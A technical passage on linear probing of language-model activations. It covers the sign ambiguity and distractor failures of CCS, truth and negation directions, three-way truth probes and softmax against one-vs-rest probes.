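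A third option is to choose a component's sign using examples known to be positive, as in representation engineering, a family of methods that read and steer models through directions in their activations. This means projecting the examples onto the component, measured from the centre of the data, and reversing the component if most of them fall on the negative side. The method assumes that the examples differ from the rest of the data mainly in the intended variable. If every known true statement is also about a famous city, for instance, the method may orient the component by fame and get the sign wrong for truth.

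### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

A correct sign does not help if the axis represents the wrong variable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss does not require the probe to find truth, although CCS assumes that few other features take opposite values on a statement and its negation.

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has outputs that sum to one, so its consistency loss is zero. One of the outputs is always 0, so its confidence loss is also zero. The averaged prediction is $h$, so in this example the probe achieves zero loss while answering every question by whether its letter count is even.

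A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe, one can reverse the outputs only on the questions where its answer differs from that of the arbitrary rule. Under the corrected loss, reversing the outputs on a question doesn't change that question's loss, so the total stays the same. The sign ambiguity is the special case of reversing the outputs on every question. With $n$ questions there are $2^n$ possible sets of answers, and for each set, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original.

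These theorems concern what the loss permits. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express most of these rules, and that training may not find them. But requiring the probe to be linear does little to exclude them when the training set is small, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any pattern of answers when there are fewer activations than dimensions. In practice, the rule that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

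### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to ordinary datasets. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means clustering, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and ran each method with 50 random seeds.

The first experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs that called each review "positive" or "negative". The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50% for all three methods. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. Supervised probes could still classify sentiment well, so the activations still encoded it.

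This result is puzzling at first, because both versions of a review end in the same word, so subtracting one from the other ought to cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, trace the problem to interactions between features. Suppose the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions, leaving sentiment aside, is $a + w_B$ when "Banana" follows and $a + w_S$ when "Shed" follows. The average difference is $a + \tfrac12(w_B + w_S)$. Subtracting it leaves

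$$+\tfrac12(w_B - w_S) \ \text{ for Banana}, \qquad -\tfrac12(w_B - w_S) \ \text{ for Shed}.$$

Centring has turned two unrelated words into opposite ends of an axis, and this axis can satisfy the CCS loss just as well as a truth axis can.

In a second, more realistic experiment, each prompt included a character called Alice, whose opinion of the review was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected, and the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar effect. They caution that the probes may not have captured Alice's beliefs at all, since checking whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match would give the same answers.

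In the third experiment, Alice's view was only implied. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies, and the researchers set each probe's sign using only the other half. On the company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one. Reversing the sign of these CCS probes would have corrected it for the company texts but made it wrong for the others. T5-FLAN-XXL did not show this effect.

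Even without planted features, PCA and CCS gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. In the original experiments, PCA was also nearly as accurate as CCS (70.1% against 71.2%). Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, since PCA uses the same pairs but doesn't require probabilities to sum to one.

### Normalising each cluster separately

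Laurito and colleagues propose removing the distractors before training the probe. They average the two activations of each contrast pair, which should cancel truth but keep anything the two versions share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster these averages and subtract the "Yes" and "No" means within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset. In the example above, this removes the Banana reviews' own average difference, $a + w_B$, including the word's entire contribution.

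They tested this on Mistral-7B with film reviews, again using 50 probes per setting.

| Experiment | Method | Accuracy with ordinary normalisation | Accuracy with cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

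The gains are large, except for PCA with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues did. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, and they could not replicate the experiment with her implied opinion on the three models they tried. The original results may therefore overstate how often CCS fails in this way, although the random-word failure replicated clearly.

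Cluster normalisation does not help determine whose knowledge a probe recovers. On a dataset of common misconceptions, CCS accuracy was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the accuracies were 0.65 and 0.76.

The method also depends on each cluster containing questions with both answers. If the answer to every question in a cluster is yes, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's mean then removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

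### Label-free probing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has done more to explain CCS than to fix it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each term of the loss alone. On five datasets where CCS works well, the consistency term gave 60–70% accuracy and the confidence term gave 81–100%. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Consistency is uninformative along a direction with hardly any variation, because the probe's outputs are all close to 0.5 and any two of them sum to about one.

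They replace the loss with a problem that has an exact solution. In one version, the best direction is the unit vector $v$ that makes

$$\sum_i (v \cdot \phi_i^+)(v \cdot \phi_i^-)$$

as negative as possible, so that the two members of each pair fall far out on opposite sides. This removes the dependence on random starting points, which can be severe. On one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 seeds, and the exact solution scored 82%. But $v$ appears twice in each product, so $-v$ does equally well and the sign is still open.

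The solution also ranks further directions by how strongly they separate the pairs, which can expose a wrong axis. On COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run. Someone without labels would at least have seen that there were two strong directions. On negated statements, the same method finds separate directions for truth and polarity.

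Another approach is to test whether a probe gives opposite answers to opposite statements. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, train CCS on matched harmful and safe statements, each followed by "Yes" or "No". Their contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements of a pair or rejects both. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this moved the index by 0.322 on average, compared with 0.073 for rewording the pairs, so the index does respond to negation. However, it gives almost no information about the probe's sign. In their worked examples, a model that accepts the safe statement scores 0.17 and one that accepts the harmful statement scores 0.20. If the outputs for "Yes" and "No" sum to one, reversing the probe leaves the index unchanged.

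Methods that do not use linear probes also depend on which concepts are prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for a set of labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent according to the model. When the researchers preferred poems that mention the sun but asked the model only which poem was better, the method did no better than guessing.

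*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. The researchers compared CCS, PCA, prompting methods and several combinations on Llama 3.1 models, and found that none performed reliably. Adding a character who agreed with one of the proposed solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than 2 points for most methods. When the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was factually correct, all methods except ensembles of PCA probes followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. The researchers tried cluster normalisation on only some of the datasets, and judged that it did not change their conclusions.

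They also varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. When every solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse, as expected if centring removes truth along with the answer words. But this would not explain why both methods did as well as on balanced data, or better, when every solution was incorrect.

Even in this study, the researchers used labels to choose the sign of the unsupervised probes, keeping the orientation with the higher AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so reversing a probe turns 0.8 into 0.2. Alternatively, training on easy, labelled problems supplies both the axis and the sign. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least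 99% of the training commands were safe. But in the 8-billion-parameter model the same approach reached only 0.67, and it too followed political leaning on the politicians' statements.

In their last test, on absent cases, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value and so should score near the middle of the axis. Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC over 0.8, but every method that had no labels for the task spread the political statements almost as widely along the axis as the maths solutions.

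## Are truth and falsehood two ends of one axis?

Truth is the most closely studied signed variable, and researchers usually probe for it by assuming a single axis, with true statements at one end and false ones at the other. They have tested this assumption by adding negated statements to their data, to see whether the same axis separates true from false for both "is" and "is not". They have also added statements with no truth value, to see whether falsehood lies opposite truth or elsewhere.

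### The truth direction and negation

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced the simplest of these probes, which uses the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, $v = \mu_T - \mu_F$. The version that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested scores a statement as $h \cdot \Sigma^{-1}v$ plus an offset, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within each class. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ term gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

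Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) showed that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. The researchers could still separate true from false statements of both kinds, but they needed a two-dimensional subspace to describe the separation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) repeats their design on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba.

The design crosses truth with polarity, which gives four kinds of statement: affirmative and true (AT), affirmative and false (AF), negated and true (NT), and negated and false (NF). Each polarity then has its own truth direction:

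$$t_A = \mu_{AT} - \mu_{AF}, \qquad t_N = \mu_{NT} - \mu_{NF}.$$

Their sum, $t_A + t_N$, is the general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. Their difference is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Regrouping its terms gives

$$t_A - t_N = (\mu_{AT} + \mu_{NF}) - (\mu_{AF} + \mu_{NT}).$$

"Mâcon is in France" is affirmative and true, and "Mâcon is not in France" is negated and false. Both name the right country. The statements in the other bracket, such as "Mâcon is in Ecuador" and "Mâcon is not in Ecuador", name a wrong one. For simple facts like these, then, the polarity-sensitive direction tracks whether the two names belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims about them. (Vicidomini calls it the polarity direction, but it doesn't separate affirmative from negated statements. That would take $\mu_{AT} + \mu_{AF} - \mu_{NT} - \mu_{NF}$.)

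Suppose a model stores general truth on one coordinate with strength 2 and whether the names match on another with strength 3. Then $t_A = (4, 6)$ and $t_N = (4, -6)$.

| Statement | Kind | Activation (truth, match) | Score on $t_A$ | Score on $t_A + t_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mâcon is in France | AT | (2, 3) | 26 | 16 |
| Mâcon is in Ecuador | AF | (−2, −3) | −26 | −16 |
| Mâcon is not in Ecuador | NT | (2, −3) | −10 | 16 |
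| Mâcon is not in France | NF | (−2, 3) | 10 | −16 |

A probe trained on the affirmative statements separates them perfectly but misclassifies every negated statement. Truth and match always agree on affirmative statements, so the probe uses both. They disagree on negated statements, where match determines the probe's output because it is stronger. If truth were stronger, the probe would still work on negated statements, but with a smaller margin. If the two were equally strong, $t_A$ and $t_N$ would be perpendicular and the probe would perform at chance on negated statements.

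Vicidomini's measurements are similar to those in the table. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415, compared with −0.385 in the example. The affirmative axis had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked a false negated statement above a true one about 92% of the time. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

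With labels and equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the match cancels out of the overall difference in means between true and false, which is $\tfrac12(t_A + t_N)$. Without labels, the top component of the differences between true and false statements can be the match instead of truth. In the example, these differences are (4, 6) and (4, −6), whose squares sum to 32 along the truth coordinate and 72 along the match coordinate. Vicidomini found the same in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the pairs mixed both polarities, the leading direction of the differences had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with general truth.

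Bürger and colleagues built a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) to handle negation. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad implement it, TTPD fits one direction for truth and one for polarity, projects each activation onto both, and trains a classifier on the two projections. The polarity projection lets the classifier correct for any shift that negation causes in the truth score. The final score is a weighted sum of the two projections, so it is itself a projection onto one combined direction. The two dimensions describe how truth and negation interact in the activations, but one well-chosen direction can still separate true statements from false ones, whether or not they are negated.

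### How much of truth fits on one axis?

Vicidomini also asks how well a single axis works on statements without negation. The main dataset has 45 pairs of statements about common facts, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis is the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest, as with PCA on contrast pairs, and labels then determine its sign.

This axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 on held-out pairs at the best layer. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the score, so Vicidomini reran the whole procedure 200 times with "true" and "false" randomly swapped within pairs. Those runs averaged 0.588, and none reached 0.938. A logistic probe trained on the full activations reached 0.989.

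| Dataset | Single axis | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200. TruthfulQA adds other kinds of question. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less or when the facts are more varied.

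But a full linear probe also reads a single direction, so the table compares two ways of choosing one. A single direction can separate the common facts almost perfectly (0.989). The probe may do better because it combines several truth directions, for example one for geography and another for chemistry, or because it has learned to cancel noise that overlaps with the truth axis. The gap alone can't distinguish these explanations. Giving the classifier a second component of the differences was a more direct test, and it didn't help on the common facts (0.931 against 0.938).

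Small changes to the text, such as removing a full stop, also affect the result. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there, so the last token was identical in both members of a pair. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the axis partly reflected which word came last. The average gap between probe and axis over six models then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look almost one-dimensional.

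For affirmative statements about familiar facts, one axis accounts for most of the separation between true and false. This doesn't establish whether the model represents falsehood as the opposite of truth, which can be tested only with inputs that are neither true nor false.

### Adding statements that are neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the largest test of this kind. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it above a threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if both fall short. A model can therefore lack support for a statement without having any support for its negation.

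They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven were base models and nine had chat or instruction training. Besides the city statements, they used 6,903 statements about which drugs treat which diseases and 8,500 about the meanings of words. Like the city data, both sets include negated statements and a third class of statements that use invented names, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia."

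The paper's probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), learns which tokens carry the truth value instead of assuming that the last one does. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia". The method treats each sentence as a bag of token activations and labels only the bag. It fits a first classifier to the bags and uses it to score every token. High-scoring tokens in the final part of the claim become positive examples, and all other tokens become negative ones. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, then learns a direction from these relabelled tokens.

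Doing this once per class gives separate probes for true, false and neither. Each probe is one-vs-rest, meaning it separates its own class from the other two, so the "is-false" probe need not point the opposite way from the "is-true" probe. A further step turns the three scores into probabilities.

To compare binary probes on the same task, the researchers needed a way for these probes to output "neither". They used conformal prediction, which compares a new score with scores from held-out statements whose labels are known. If a statement scores too close to the boundary to be a typical true or false statement, the method rejects both labels, which counts as "neither". For a probe that separates true from false well, "neither" is therefore a band in the middle of the axis. The method is designed so that about a tenth of ordinary true and false statements also fall in this band.

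Statements about invented names usually didn't fall in the band around zero, where most of them should be if truth were a signed axis with invented names at zero. The table gives the shares for invented cities in two pairs of Gemma models.

| Model | Difference in means: true / false / neither | TTPD: true / false / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.04 / 0.79 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.95 / 0.02 |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 0.32 / 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.01 / 0.09 |
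| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 / 0.66 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 0.79 / 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

TTPD classified every statement about an invented city as false in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, and 98% of them as true in the chat version. This is a serious failure for a lie detector, since chat training alone can move such statements from one end of the true-false scale to the other.

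This is weaker evidence about how the models store truth. If a direction were present for true statements and absent for false ones, invented names would score like false statements, as they do in the base model. The chat model's result would then require the reverse, a direction present for false statements and absent for true ones, and it seems unlikely that chat training reversed how truth is stored. A simpler explanation is that unfamiliar names have their own direction. The binary probes were trained only on real names, so their training didn't determine how much their direction overlaps with the one for unfamiliarity. Even in a model with a perfectly signed truth axis, a small positive overlap would push invented names towards "true", and a small negative one would push them towards "false".

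Probes trained on the invented statements did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad score three-way classification with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. Without the option to abstain, sAwMIL averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on drugs and 0.87 on words across models. The difference-in-means probe, read at the last token, scored 0.60 to 0.80 on cities, 0.48 to 0.60 on drugs and 0.36 to 0.42 on words, depending on the model.

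Part of this advantage comes from training on the third class. A three-way SVM trained only on last tokens performed comparably to sAwMIL there, so most of the gain at that position doesn't depend on sAwMIL's more elaborate method. That method matters more when a probe has to score a whole sentence without being told where the claim ends. In that setting, the difference-in-means probe classified every city statement in Llama-3-8B as true, whether it was true, false or about an invented place. This is probably because the researchers kept only the highest token score in each sentence, which favours whichever answer is coded as positive, in this case "true".

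The three-way probes also carried over to other subjects. After training on word definitions, sAwMIL scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on drugs. After training on statements about cities, which all share one template, it scored 0.62 on drugs and 0.63 on word definitions. This is good evidence that the probes learned more than the vocabulary of one dataset. But the third class consists of invented names in every dataset, so a direction for unfamiliar names would carry over too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list this among their limitations and suggest testing more natural cases, such as facts from after a model's training.

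### Steering along the truth direction

To find out whether the models use these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in". They added the truth direction to the activation of the last token, or subtracted it, and measured the change in log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. Writing $\Delta$ for these changes, the effect is

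$$\beta_3 = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}}).$$

The second bracket removes any shift that affects all words alike. Dividing by the residual standard deviation and dropping the sign gives the normalized interaction effect, which the researchers pooled over all 48 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows results at the stronger dose.

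| Direction | Normalized interaction effect | 95% interval | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 of 48 |
| SVM, is-true | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 of 48 |

The difference-in-means direction was clearly the weakest. The intervals for TTPD and sAwMIL overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't show that sAwMIL steers better than a binary method that accounts for negation.

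The measured effect is also weak evidence about whether truth and falsehood are opposites. Suppose that adding the direction raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.4, subtracting it lowers the log-probability by 0.4, and random words don't change. The effect is 0.8, but it would also be 0.8 if adding the direction raised the log-probability by 0.8 and subtracting it did nothing. Only the first case looks like a signed axis. The score also ignores sign, so a direction that lowered the log-probability by 0.4 when added and raised it by 0.4 when subtracted would score 0.8 too. The researchers steered only with the is-true directions, so they did not test whether is-false has an effect of its own.

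### What the angle between the two directions shows

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue mainly from geometry that truth and falsehood are not opposites. If the two shared one axis, they reason, the is-true and is-false directions would have a cosine near −1. The cosines they found were less negative than that, and sAwMIL's were less negative than the SVM's. The effective rank of the two directions together was 1.73 for the SVM and 1.93 for sAwMIL. They conclude from this that truth and falsehood span two dimensions and are related but not opposite.

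Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over the dimensions it spans. One turns the singular values of the matrix into shares $p_i$ that sum to one, and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

For two unit vectors the result is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular. Some definitions take the shares from the singular values and others from their squares, which changes the angle that a given effective rank implies. Taking the directions as unit vectors with a negative cosine $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1 - c}$ and $\sqrt{1 + c}$, and the reported ranks correspond to these angles:

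| Probe | Effective rank | Angle, using singular values | Angle, using their squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1.73 | 145° (cosine −0.82) | 122° (cosine −0.53) |
| sAwMIL | 1.93 | 120° (cosine −0.50) | 105° (cosine −0.27) |

Now suppose that true, false and neither lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Call the centred class means $v_T$, $v_F$ and $v_N$, which sum to zero. With equally large classes, the difference in means between true statements and the rest is

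$$v_T - \tfrac12(v_F + v_N) = \tfrac32 v_T,$$

so each one-vs-rest direction points at its own corner. Any two of these directions meet at 120°, the usual angle for three evenly spaced categories. Their effective rank is 1.93 if the shares come from the singular values, the same as sAwMIL's, and 1.75 if they come from the squares, close to the SVM's. Under either definition, then, one of the two probes has about the angle that an equilateral triangle predicts.

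In that triangle, truth and falsehood are mirror images, with equal lengths and equal distances from "neither". An effective rank of 1.93 is therefore compatible with perfect symmetry. The is-true and is-false directions are not fully opposite simply because there is a third category.

The triangle need not be equilateral either. Take a model with a perfectly signed truth axis, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and let unfamiliar names move a statement a distance $s$ along a separate direction, to $(0, s)$. The one-vs-rest directions are then $(1.5, -s/2)$ and $(-1.5, -s/2)$, with cosine

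$$\frac{s^2 - 9}{s^2 + 9}.$$

This is −1 when $s = 0$, −0.5 when $s = \sqrt3$, and 0 when $s = 3$. Every angle in the table above corresponds to an $s$ between about 0.9 and 2.3. These values are not extreme in a model where true and false lie 2 apart, so one signed truth axis plus a direction for unfamiliar names could produce all the reported geometry.

The training procedure may also explain why sAwMIL's directions were less opposed than the SVM's. The SVM compares last tokens only with other last tokens. For sAwMIL, "the rest" also includes early tokens such as "The city of", which don't yet make a claim. Completed true and false statements presumably differ from those tokens in a shared way. Suppose this shared difference has length $h$, truth adds +1 and falsehood −1 along a perpendicular axis, and the early tokens dominate the rest. The directions for true and false are then roughly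 $(1, h)$ and $(-1, h)$, which are perpendicular at $h = 1$. The wider comparison group would therefore produce weaker opposition even with a single truth axis, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the weaker opposition in sAwMIL, their better probe, as a sign of how models encode truth.

These calculations use differences in means and equally large classes. The exact angles would change with an SVM, which gives most weight to the examples near its boundary, and with the real classes, which differ in size. But a one-vs-rest direction always depends on what the rest contains. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) study this dependence in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They train a probe to separate true statements from all others, then measure how far its boundary moves when they change the definition of truth.

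The study shows that a binary truth probe is unreliable on statements outside its two classes, and that a probe can learn to recognise invented names as a third class. Whether models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically remains open. The angle between two directions could not show this on its own, because it is the same measured from either direction. A better test would compare how far fictional claims, invented names and facts from after the model's training lie from the mean of the true statements and the mean of the false ones. If all three lay closer to the false mean, that would suggest a truth direction that is either present or absent.

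### Single neurons that carry the verdict

Another approach is to look for the components that turn a model's judgement into the word "true" or "false". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model for a verdict on pairs of statements that differed only in the asserted fact. They then replaced individual neurons' activations on one statement with their activations on the other, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct verdict fell.

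One neuron in Llama-3-8B accounted for 52.7% of the total preference. In each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two neurons together accounted for 53.9% to 56.6%. These neurons supported the correct verdict on both true and false statements. A neuron's activation is a single number, so over half of the difference between the verdicts in these models passes through one or two numbers.

The researchers listed candidate neurons by their output weights, and a neuron qualified if words for truth or falsity were among those it most promoted or most suppressed. It didn't have to act as a signed axis between truth and falsity, promoting words for one and suppressing words for the other.

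Support for both verdicts also doesn't imply that a neuron is signed. For example, a neuron might be active on true statements and inactive on false ones, and add 2 to the score of "True" whenever it is active. Silencing it on a true statement lowers the model's preference for "True" by 2, and activating it on a false statement lowers the preference for "False" by 2. The neuron therefore supports both verdicts equally, even though it signals only truth.

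Ahmad and colleagues also gradually changed the main neurons' values from those on the original statement to those on the opposite statement. Of the 81 other components they tracked, mostly in later layers, 68 responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 worked against the main neurons, so weakening the truth signal also weakened the opposition to it. Vicidomini reports a similar effect in smaller models, where the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that contain these neurons) start to write against the truth axis soon after the layer where truth is easiest to read. Removing that part of their output made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

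We would expect a proportional response if later components read truth as a signed quantity, but also if they read it as a quantity that runs from absent to present. Ahmad and colleagues place the neutral point halfway between a neuron's values on the two statements, which makes the values opposite by construction, just as centring two class means does. The main neuron's value on the statement about Staakess would give an independent neutral point, and so help distinguish the two kinds of signal.

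## How should a probe handle more than two exclusive categories?

One signed score can separate true from false, but a variable with three or more values usually needs a score for each. A softmax probe learns all the scores together and turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}.$$

The alternative is a set of one-vs-rest probes, each trained separately to classify whether one category is present. The choice affects what the probe directions mean and what the outputs can show when none of the categories is present.

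### A softmax weight means nothing by itself

As with a language model's output vectors, adding the same vector $a$ to every class weight $w_k$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $\exp(a \cdot h)$ cancels. The probabilities depend only on differences between classes:

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = \exp\big((w_j - w_k) \cdot h + b_j - b_k\big).$$

Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh show that, with two classes, the softmax reduces to ordinary logistic regression with the single weight vector $w_1 - w_2$.

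So the angle between two softmax weights can be almost anything. The opposite weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give exactly the same outputs as (1, 5) and (−1, 5), whose cosine is 0.92. This also matters for steering, because adding $w_k$ to an activation is a different edit from adding $w_k + a$, even though shifting every weight by $a$ doesn't change the training loss.

One way to remove the freedom is to fix one class's weight at zero, as *Fisher Width* (2026) does. Every other weight then measures a contrast with that baseline class. A more even-handed convention makes the weights sum to zero by subtracting their average:

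$$\tilde w_k = w_k - \frac1K\sum_j w_j = \frac1K\sum_j (w_k - w_j).$$

The right-hand side shows that $\tilde w_k$ is an average contrast between class $k$ and the classes in the probe, so adding or dropping a class changes it. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) notes that this choice has the smallest norm of all the equivalent weight matrices. A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, therefore selects it, though *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) points out that unpenalized offsets stay undetermined. Gradient descent without a penalty doesn't select it, because the gradients for the $K$ weights sum to zero and so the sum of the weights stays at its random starting value.

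The sum-to-zero convention makes weights comparable between probes, but it also forces some opposition between them. Two weight vectors that sum to zero are always exactly opposite, and three of equal length are always 120° apart, so these angles aren't evidence of how the model represents the classes. The same is true of centred class means.

### Forced choice

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so a softmax probe cannot indicate that no category applies, or that two apply at once. Checking whether all the raw scores are low doesn't help if the weights and offsets each sum to zero across categories, because the scores then sum to zero on every input and can't all be low. One-vs-rest probabilities don't have to sum to one, so they can all be low, or more than one can be high.

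Suppose a model stores the language of a text on three perpendicular axes, with French at (3, 0, 0), Spanish at (0, 3, 0) and Russian at (0, 0, 3). A line of Python code is at (0, 0, 0). The softmax score for each language is twice its coordinate. Each one-vs-rest probe uses the difference in means between its language and the other two, scaled to score +6 on its own language and −6 on the others.

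| Input | Activation | Softmax: French / Spanish / Russian | One-vs-rest: French / Spanish / Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sentence | (3, 0, 0) | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Line of Python | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.12 |
| French and Spanish mixed | (3, 3, 0) | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.00 |
| Could be French or Spanish | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.00 |

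The one-vs-rest probes all reject the Python code. The softmax probe assigns each language a probability of one third, as it would for a text equally likely to be in any of them. It also barely distinguishes a text written in two of the languages from one that could be in either.

This advantage is fragile, because both kinds of probe were trained only on the three languages. If the line of Python had a third of the usual French component, (1, 0, 0), the softmax probe would give French a probability of 0.79 and the one-vs-rest probe would give it 0.66. Including training examples that belong to none of the three languages helps. If the French probe's negative examples were equal parts Spanish, Russian and Python, with the Python at the origin, the boundary halfway between the French and negative means would move just far enough to reject the line of Python.

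With only two categories, one-vs-rest probes offer no advantage. If the categories are "true" and "false", every example that isn't "true" is "false", so the two probes share one boundary with the sign reversed, and their outputs sum to one.

Software can also reintroduce the forced choice. Tom (2019) explains in *Probabilities for LogisticRegression and LDA*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, that the library divides one-vs-rest probabilities by their sum. This turns the three values of 0.12 for the Python into 0.33 each, so the output no longer shows that none of the categories is likely. The three-way truth probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also normalizes its scores, using a softmax, but the conformal step that follows can return several labels or none.

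Another solution is to make "none" its own class. The best-known experiments with such a probe used a board game, where a square can be empty. They revealed a problem that neither kind of probe solves.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer (8 layers, with activations of 512 numbers) on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board, colours or rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

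To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained softmax probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they had on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

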